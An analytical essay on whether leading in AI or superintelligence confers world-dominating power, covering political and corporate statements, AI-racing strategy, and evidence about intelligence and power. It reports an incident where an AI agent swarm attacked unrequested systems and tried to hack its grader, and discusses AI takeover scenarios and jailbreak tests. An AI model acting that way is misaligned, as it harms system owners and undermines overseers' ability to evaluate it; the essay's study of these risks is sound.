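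The next day Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins Superintelligence wins", according to *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (Innocent, 2026). He added that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. In the same speech he announced that US documents would from then on call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake, as *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports. The new slogan sounds like Bostrom when read alone, but if every AI system is a superintelligence, it means the same as the old one. Trump did not explain in these remarks what the winner could do to everybody else.

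### Zuckerberg's two arguments

Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published on 10 August 2026, contains two quite different accounts of what a lead in AI is worth.

One argument is commercial. Zuckerberg calls AI probably the most competitive industry in history, in which rivals copy innovations within months. He says customers always want the best model, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". He concludes that the United States should build power stations and data centres faster, keep its export controls on chips, and avoid any rule that delays American models even by a month. He thinks the leading nations will shape how far democratic values, prosperity and security spread. But if rivals copy innovations within months, a two-month lead looks much more useful for winning customers than for ruling anyone.

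The other account is close to Bostrom's. Zuckerberg writes that once AI systems can improve themselves, any company that does not devote a lot of computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. A self-improving system might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers, and become "the singular superintelligence we fear". Unlike Andreessen, he accepts that such a system would pursue goals of its own.

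Zuckerberg's answer is that companies should create a balance of power by giving superintelligence to billions of people. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they ought to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He also says companies should commit most of their computing power to those people's goals and only a minority to AI self-improvement.

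Zuckerberg's own figure shows how this plan could fail. If self-improving AI had a tenth of the world's computing power and became 100 times as efficient while the rest stayed the same, it would hold about 92 per cent of the effective total (10 ÷ 10.9). The balance would survive only if the discovery quickly spread to the other nine-tenths, or if several companies made it at about the same time. Zuckerberg mentions the second possibility but cannot guarantee it.

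He also wants balance among individuals, companies and AI systems, but he wants America and its allies to be ahead of other nations. He defends publishing models openly and letting developers train new models on the output of existing ones, though both would help the foreign laboratories he hopes to slow. These policies make more sense as a strategy for Meta, which makes its money by reaching billions of people, than as a way to keep a national lead.

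Most of these speakers spend far longer on how to get a lead than on how a lead turns into dominance:

| Text | What the leader gains | How the lead brings it |
|---|---|---|
| Putin, 2017 | Control of other states | No explanation |
| Andreessen, 2023 | Growth and military strength; political control abroad, if China leads | Better technology; networks, loans and apps that carry the leader's AI |
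| Vance, February 2025 | Market share and standards; control over customers, if the supplier is authoritarian | Dependence on foreign equipment |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Market share, standards, growth and military superiority | The largest ecosystem sets the standards; the armed forces adopt AI |
| Zuckerberg, August 2026 | Market share, prosperity, security and influence over values; in the extreme case, power over everyone | Wide distribution; in the extreme case, self-improvement |
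| Trump, 2026 | "Wins", undefined | No explanation |

### What China says it wants

In July 2017, some weeks before Putin's remark, China's State Council published a national plan for AI. The Council called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kelly was referring to this plan when he said that China had been "executing it relentlessly". The targets were largely industrial, though. By 2030 the core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan, and related industries more than 10 trillion. The Council said that using AI throughout the economy would bring growth, technological leadership and greater national security.

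Later statements put even more weight on using AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. That August the State Council launched its "AI Plus" programme, which covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, but it sets no date for building a superintelligence.

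China's military goals are more openly competitive. In a 2019 defence white paper, China said that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, and Xi has called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent weapons. Abroad, China officially presents itself as opposing dominance by any country, and it has good reason to do so because it is behind in chips. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

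In China, talk of superintelligence comes mainly from companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI laboratory DeepSeek, has said that its goal is AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said that AGI was certain and only a first step toward superintelligence. Wu was presenting a strategy for Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, and the dominance at stake was commercial.

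Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, who thinks the story of this race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The official documents support this view about superintelligence, but Beijing does see some contest in AI, since its 2017 plan describes one. Public documents would look much the same if China had a secret programme, although Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race.

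The United States has not acted as if the winner takes everything, either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, and at one point allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues worry that the slogans could still come true. Chinese leaders who keep hearing that the first country to reach superintelligence will rule the others may decide that they must not come second.

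## How did fear of superintelligence become an argument for an American lead?

Some of the most influential arguments for an American lead come from people who first worked on AI safety. Aschenbrenner was on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control superintelligence. The company fired him in April 2024 after he raised concerns about security, according to a course page at Aalborg University. Amodei was publishing research on the risks of AI in 2016, before he co-founded Anthropic. Both accept that a superintelligence could overpower everyone else and that its makers might fail to control it. They add that China will build one too, probably with less care, and conclude that the United States and its allies should stay ahead and use some of their lead to make the technology safe.

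### Aschenbrenner and the Gulf War

*Situational Awareness*, the essay series Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, argues that AGI is plausible by 2027 if computing power keeps growing and algorithms keep improving steadily. A company could then run huge numbers of copies as AI researchers, and within about a year they would develop AI far more capable than any human. In other sciences, the new system could make a century's worth of discoveries in a decade, according to AI Law Wiki's summary of the series. Robots would take over physical work as well. The first country to build such a system would have weapons that its rivals could not match.

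Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that a technological lead wins wars. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he notes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, while the American-led coalition had no real advantage in troops, tanks or artillery. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided munitions, sensors and early stealth aircraft. The difference, he writes, "wasn't godlike or unfathomable". He argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive.

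These figures are roughly consistent. If superintelligence packs a century of progress into a decade, science runs at ten times its usual speed, and a lead of two or three years equals the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years. But Aschenbrenner also says that a lead of mere months could be overwhelming. At ten times the usual speed, six months equals only five years of ordinary progress. For six months to equal 20 to 30 years, progress would have to run at 40 to 60 times the usual speed. Kokotajlo considered speeds in that range, but the claim about months still requires a much more extreme forecast than the claim about years.

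The comparison has other weaknesses. The coalition's better weapons were already in service with trained crews, whereas somebody would still have to build and test whatever a superintelligence designed. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Victory also did not give the coalition control of Iraq, where Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for safety. One heading in the chapter reads "Maintaining a healthy lead will be decisive for safety". He argues that a country two years ahead could slow down during an intelligence explosion to check that it still controlled its systems, but a country two months ahead could not risk the delay.

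Dubach reviewed these forecasts in 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found them more accurate on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected governments to treat AI as a security emergency, but they signed commercial deals and loosened export controls. Dubach also notes that the plan depends on AI remaining controllable, and that research on deceptive behaviour in AI models has weakened the case for optimism about control. Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund focused on AI, so he has a financial stake in his forecast.

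### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei set out his version in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good AI could do. He proposed that democracies form an "entente", or alliance. As *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* describes the plan, the allies would control the supply chain for powerful AI, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from authoritarian states. They would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer a share of its benefits to countries that supported them (the carrot). Eventually, even autocracies would find it better to stop competing.

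In *The AGI entente delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark replied that this strategy works against American security, whatever one's view of China. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control the AI the winner would build.

In January 2025, Amodei (2025) and a co-author wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that AI would probably become the most powerful and strategic technology in history. Later that month, he argued that export controls should stop China from taking a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything" (404 Media, *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*). He also shared Aschenbrenner's view that a lead helps safety. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were neck and neck, there would be "basically nothing preventing both sides" from pushing on, because the technology has so much economic and military value.

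Amodei (2026) describes this power most fully in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January. He asks readers to imagine that a "country of geniuses" appears in about 2027. Its 50 million people are each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, and it can take ten actions for every one that other countries take. He thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He thinks the best objection is that AI has no body, but answers that it could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up the development of robots, and get people to act for it, since people already do a lot of work for others they have never met.

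If the geniuses have aims of their own, they pose the danger Bostrom described. If they obey a dictator or a company, their controller holds the same power, which Amodei lists as a separate danger. So a person can go from fearing superintelligence itself to fearing that someone else will control it, while still assuming that intelligence brings decisive power.

Amodei also shifts from the narrow sense of intelligence to the wide one. He defines the intelligence of powerful AI by its skill in subjects such as biology, programming and mathematics, but his 50 million geniuses are also more capable than any statesman.

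Amodei is especially worried about the Chinese Communist Party, because China is already autocratic and runs a high-tech surveillance state. He describes swarms of armed drones, surveillance of everything anyone says or does, and at worst a "global totalitarian dictatorship". According to The Decoder, he also demands that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

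*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarianism describes how a country treats its own people. Amodei himself says the Chinese people are most likely to suffer from the party's AI. The claim that repression at home leads to domination abroad therefore needs its own evidence.

### Anthropic's four fronts

The company offered some in May 2026. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on AI competition between the United States and China, accuses the party of hacking governments and corporations across the world, and of exporting surveillance technology that helps other autocrats stifle dissent. Both do harm outside China, though both fall well short of ruling other countries. Most of the paper is about how to keep China from leading in AI, and it divides the contest into four fronts:

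- Intelligence: which countries develop the most capable models.
- Domestic adoption: which countries integrate AI best into business and government.
- Global distribution: whose chips, data centres and models the world economy runs on.
- Resilience: which countries stay politically stable through the economic transition.

Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it expects better models to change the balance of power between states the most, and to win customers as well. But it says that "intelligence alone is not sufficient", since China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster and selling them more cheaply. Anthropic dislikes the word "race", which suggests a finish line, because it expects the contest for advantage to continue.

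In May Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, and thought that the United States and its allies could extend this lead to 12 to 24 months, mainly by controlling chips. An analysis it cites put Huawei's output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories kept up anyway by smuggling chips, using data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, had already called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Tighter controls would also help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its estimates but not evidence that they are wrong.

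Anthropic imagines two versions of 2028:

| | If Washington tightens its controls | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing | American models are only a few months ahead |
| Domestic adoption | AI brings the United States unprecedented growth | China puts AI to use faster, in its economy and its armed forces |
| Global distribution | Chinese firms compete only in a few autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
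| Security | The American advantage deters aggression | Chinese hackers get further into vital systems in most countries |

The second scenario is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be overwhelming. In it, American laboratories are still a few months ahead, yet the balance of power shifts towards China, and democracies get no security advantage from having developed the technology first. Even the first scenario fits only the weak form of the claim that leadership in AI brings power. With a lead of up to two years, the United States deters its rivals, attracts allies and gains leverage in talks with Beijing, but does not dominate.

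### Slowing down without falling behind

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies wanted the option of going slower. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Amodei, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was time to slow down.

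Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mostly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

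He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would check that they had. He proposes three steps. First, each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and speed limits, with help from their governments. Third, democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian states, while the United States keeps its export controls.

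According to *The Race to What?*, a critical reply by Bauschard (2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Those projects would run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and even if those risks did not materialize, they would be in a position "to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

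This treats the lead as time that can be used, but the lead looks too short. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, but in May his company was confident only of a lead of several months. Using up the whole lead would also let China catch up, creating the neck-and-neck race he warned about in the ChinaTalk interview.

One way to make time for safety work is to lengthen the American lead. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to gain from tighter export controls match the year or two that Amodei wants for safety. In his plan, the controls serve both to win the race and to provide time for the slowdown.

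Another way is to slow China at the same time. The American Enterprise Institute warned against a unilateral pause in 2025, and its *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) makes a slowdown conditional on Chinese restraint in return. *America First* suggests, as speculation, that an American slowdown might slow China somewhat even without such restraint, if Chinese laboratories learn a great deal from American models.

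In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A lead of several months could absorb that delay. Anthropic's own experiment with a 14-day wait would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept it up.

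Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and negotiate a deal with China. If the talks fail, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Because neither Lifland nor Amodei wants China to win, much of their disagreement is about how long it would take to make AI safe.

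Supporters of a race also start from self-improvement, and conclude that slowing down is too dangerous. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the weapons company Anduril, as saying that a country that falls behind in a technology that keeps improving itself may never catch up. Amodei would agree that falling behind is dangerous, but he thinks there is room to slow down before that happens. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who fear a Chinese victory misread what China can do. The title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet missile lead that did not exist.

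### From a better model to domination

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never shows how a lead in AI would become military domination. He calls the argument an "incomplete link chain", a debaters' term for reasoning with missing steps.

Bauschard first asks what the lead is in. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has better robots, or more AI in its factories and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. China would have a serious advantage if its AI could attack American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. But someone would have to show that the attacks worked outside a benchmark, and that the advantage survived countermeasures and lasted beyond the next model release.

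Amodei's own example is drones, which need minerals, components, factories, trained units and transport to the battlefield. A better model can help design and steer drones, but it cannot supply what they need. China already makes most of the world's small drones, so it could be formidable in a drone war even with the second-best AI.

Security analysts do not take the link between AGI and power for granted either. *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines how AGI could reduce American or Chinese power as well as increase it.

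The best reply to Bauschard is in Anthropic's paper from four months earlier. The company argues that military AI can advance without new factories, because a government could deploy a model's new skill in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms "in weeks, not years". Its main example, Claude Mythos Preview, can find software flaws and chain them together without human help. Anthropic released the model to selected partners in April 2026, and developers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. Anthropic adds that AI will speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so a country ahead in AI would also get ahead in many other technologies.

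Mythos is the kind of specific capability gap that Bauschard asks for. The reply works well for cyberattacks, which need little equipment, and for existing drones that can run new software, but less well for new weapons, which somebody has to build. Mythos also gives some idea of what a real lead is worth. An American company had the model first, and it made some software safer, but nothing public suggests that it gave Washington new leverage over Beijing. A far more capable model might, though we can't tell from Mythos whether it would.

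Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. The charge is only partly fair, because Amodei says in the disputed passage that China might lose control of its AI and would be dangerous even if it did not. But the United States could also lose control of its AI, and its lead would then be of no use to it.

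Amodei answers that American companies are more careful, and Anthropic has some figures to support him. In 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But the jailbreak test measures protection against misuse by people, not against loss of control, and the incident that alarmed Amodei in September involved agents from OpenAI, an American company.

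Pursuing a large American lead could also start the conflict that its supporters hope to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were nearing AGI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable. *Superintelligence Strategy*, also from 2025, likewise predicts that rivals will sabotage a project that comes too close. Anthropic thinks an overwhelming lead would deter aggression. It might once established, but the risk Bauschard describes arises earlier, while China still has time to prevent that lead.

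## Does greater intelligence give greater power?

Every argument so far depends on the premise that a more intelligent actor is better able to get its way. That is true almost by definition for intelligence in the wide sense, so the claim that needs evidence is that better reasoning and problem-solving help an actor get its way.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. As Häggström (2021) reports, they find that the premise about AI becoming superintelligent concerns general intelligence, while the premise that an intelligent system could have any goal concerns a more limited, instrumental kind.

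Patel thinks the link between reasoning and power is weak. He accepts that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Donald Trump has. But AI companies mostly train their systems on valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that getting better at those brings much power. He suggests that extreme power may correlate more with height than with skill at abstract reasoning.

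### Clever people and powerful people

Swedish military records allow a partial check. When military service was compulsory, nearly every Swedish man took a reasoning test at about 18. A psychologist also interviewed him and graded qualities such as maturity, energy and emotional stability. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, compared the results of 1.3 million men with their later careers. About 26,000 became chief executives. The median head of a company with assets above about $1.3 billion scored higher than 83 per cent of men on the reasoning test and 92 per cent in the interview, and was taller than 74 per cent.

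Patel's guess about height looks wrong for business, though running a Swedish company is far from extreme power. Reasoning still mattered less than character. In predicting who became a chief executive, the interview score carried about 58 per cent of the weight, reasoning 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. Fewer than a fifth of the heads of large companies were in the top 5 per cent for reasoning. For every large-company head, more than 100 men in company management had a better combination of the three traits than the median head but did not get such a job during the seven-year study.

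Politicians show much the same pattern. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, found that Swedish mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the reasoning test and members of parliament 0.84, or about 10 and 13 IQ points. Scores rose at each stage from failed candidates to members of parliament. Elected politicians also scored clearly higher than their brothers, so family background explains only part of the difference. But doctors scored higher than any group of politicians, and academic social scientists outscored the mayors on reasoning, though they had some of the lowest leadership scores. Some of this reflects choice, since many doctors who could have become mayors presumably preferred medicine.

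Intelligence may do more for groups than for individuals, which the economist Garett Jones, in *Hive Mind*, calls the paradox of IQ. Within a country, one extra IQ point predicts about 1 per cent more income per person, but across countries it predicts 6 per cent more, according to Quartz's *having smart neighbors could mean a higher income for you*. Patel uses this pattern to explain why Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor while a Britain full of people like him built an empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world.

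The paradox may be smaller than it looks. In *Questions for Garett Jones*, the economist Arnold Kling asks whether it is a statistical artefact, since averaging over many people cancels out individual luck. That could explain why the correlation is tighter between countries, but it is a weaker explanation for an effect six times as large. A post on the economics site Econlib suggests that firms pay people more equally than the value of their work would justify. If so, incomes within a country understate what ability adds. Causation also runs both ways, because rich countries have better schools and nutrition. Many of the national averages also rest on poor data.

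None of this research compares minds that differ as much as a person and a superintelligence would. Everyone in the Swedish records had one body, 24 hours in a day and no way to copy themselves. The link between reasoning and power is loose among humans, but it could be much stronger far beyond the human range. Developers could also train an AI to have the qualities that the Swedish psychologists graded.

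Katja Grace replied to the point about range in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022). She thinks people differ from one another more than this objection allows. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, and rough guesses put the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random at 400 to 2,800 points. Programs reached amateur strength in the 1950s but didn't reach world-champion level until 1997. Grace argues that if intelligence outweighed every other advantage, differences this large should already be obvious in who holds power. They are obvious in chess because players can't use any other advantage, whereas elsewhere people also have money, allies and reputations.

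### Apes and the Stone Age genius

Bostrom compares humans with other animals, where the gap in intelligence is much bigger. If a fairly small difference in brains lets people decide whether chimpanzees survive, something a little cleverer than people might decide whether people survive.

But for tens of thousands of years, people with brains like ours lived in small bands and controlled very little. They became powerful as they accumulated knowledge and learned to work together in larger numbers. Grace illustrates this with two imaginary people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob benefits from what generations like Alice's worked out, and from living among millions of people who trade with him.

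Individual cleverness is sometimes even a disadvantage. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* recounts the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over the years. Copying the elders' method avoids this harm, but a clever cook who dropped a step because the food tasted fine would slowly poison the family.

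Intelligence still matters. Miu and Morgan (2020), in *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*, simulated populations that learned both from one another and by inventing things. On hard tasks, the best results came from highly intelligent individuals who rarely invented anything and mostly recombined what others already knew. Chimpanzees have had as long as humans to build up a culture, so they presumably have so little of one because of a mental difference. The comparison with apes shows that a mental difference can lead to enormous power, given enough time, but it does not show whether the next gain in intelligence would have a similar effect.

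An AI would also start far ahead of Alice, since its developers train it on much of what humanity has written. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at drawing on this knowledge and at coordinating. If her correction is right, they may therefore be in a stronger position than the simple story about apes suggests. They might still lack things people learn by holding a job or living in a place, and they would have only the legal rights people chose to give them.

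### Cortés and his allies

Kokotajlo argues from history that an attacker can win with only a modest advantage. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he describes three European conquests of the early sixteenth century:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he took the capital of the Aztec empire, which had several million people.
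- Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at their first meeting.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from states that also had gunpowder, and in several battles had more cannons than he did.

In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, many of them from peoples who resented Aztec rule. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

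Several readers objected that disease did more than the Spaniards. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had entered the capital, killed the emperor and fled, and that it struck his allies as well. In Peru, an epidemic and a civil war had already weakened the Incas. Kokotajlo at first said that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but withdrew this caveat after reading three histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed. His best evidence is Afonso, who had no help from plague but wanted ports rather than whole empires. There was an epidemic in both cases where a few hundred Europeans brought down an empire.

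Kokotajlo also denies that he picked only the successes, but some expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Afonso himself failed to capture Aden in 1513.

Greater intelligence had little to do with these victories. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Spanish equipment could have conquered Mexico, so he gives much of the credit to strategic and diplomatic cunning, which he thinks came from experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for more than a century. An AI would have no experience of conquest, although Kokotajlo suggests that intelligence might substitute for it. The conquests are therefore better evidence of how outsiders can exploit a divided society than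 of how much power intelligence gives. They also took time, since the Spaniards did not fully control Peru until 1572.

### What thinking cannot supply

Grace argues that people often compare an AI with one person when they should compare it with a society. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. A mind somewhat better than his could still do far less than 100,000 people.

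She adds that some tasks leave little room for improvement. No machine can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, for example. In a contest, each side's gains may cancel the other's, as when a brilliant AI prosecutor meets a brilliant AI defence lawyer. People might also refuse to give AI systems property, votes or trust, which would help them gain power.

Grace also tests the standard argument for AI takeover by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do things that no individual could, yet few people expect them to destroy the world. A defender can answer that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders or report crimes. The argument then depends on AI lacking this human check, as well as on its superior ability.

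Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, objects that intelligence cannot replace experiment. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, published on The Technium, he uses "thinkism" for the belief that greater intelligence can solve problems by itself. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because science does not yet have the necessary data. Getting that data requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years.

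A better scientist would need fewer experiments because they would choose more informative ones, and an AI with enough laboratories could run thousands at once. But neither advantage would let an AI finish a ten-year study of ageing in a week. Kelly's objection is therefore strong in medicine but weak in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer almost immediately.

Elsewhere on The Technium, Kelly argues less convincingly that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A system that outperformed people on every dimension would still be smarter than humans.

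### Copies and speed

Many of these objections are about a single mind, but a company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its computers allow. One reply to Patel's essay describes a scenario in which thousands of nearly identical copies work together, each with a great physicist's understanding of theory and Trump's feel for people. A human group has to find those abilities in different people and then get those people to cooperate.

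Grace accepts that enough AI systems could take over the world, but thinks this depends on how much thinking they do in total and how much of it they direct at gaining power. They probably could not do it if together they were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations. Copies of an AI system are likely to share the same blind spots, though, so a thousand of them may all make the same mistake. They also need computers, which people own for now.

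Persuasion is one route from intelligence to power that researchers can measure. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. The next year, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested several leading models against skilled and well-paid people and found evidence of a clear difference, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table compares the change in their ratings with the change after a chat about something unrelated.

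| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but this did not significantly improve their results. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Normally it produced 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54.

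The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from speed and volume. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without the limits and about 12 with them. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. This supports the argument from speed, but gives little sign that AI has found a deep way of controlling minds.

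AI can also get people to act. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. In separate experiments, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. This worked mainly on people who already supported the cause. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

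Participants in both sets of experiments were paid and didn't have to give up much. Persuading someone to sign a petition is much easier than persuading a general to hand over an army. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

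A two-point shift could still decide a close election if one side's AI spoke to most voters and the other side had nothing similar. Reaching those voters may be harder than persuading them. The median conversation in the opinion experiments lasted 14 minutes, and few people will debate policy with a campaign's chatbot for that long without being paid.

### The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

AI has gone furthest beyond human ability in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, was proved with AI.

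The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The VP versus VNP problem is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP and had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result, for now, the year's most important in computational complexity.

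These results answer Grace's question about room for improvement, at least for mathematics. They also fit an exception she allows to her argument about societies. If no living mathematician can solve a problem alone, a thousand working together may not solve it either, so an AI that surpasses the best individual may also surpass the whole group. Kelly's objection hardly applies here, because mathematics doesn't require a laboratory.

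The systems that produced these proofs hold no office, own nothing and command nobody. Anthropic and OpenAI have gained prestige, but the proofs have not given either company authority over a government or an army. If great reasoning ability were enough for power, some sign of that power should be appearing by now.

It is early, though, and nobody asked these systems to seek power. A proof is also a poor way to gain power, because it gives nobody a reason to obey the person or machine that found it. Finding flaws in other people's software would be a better test, since the finder could use those flaws against someone who resisted.

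## How long does a lead in AI last?

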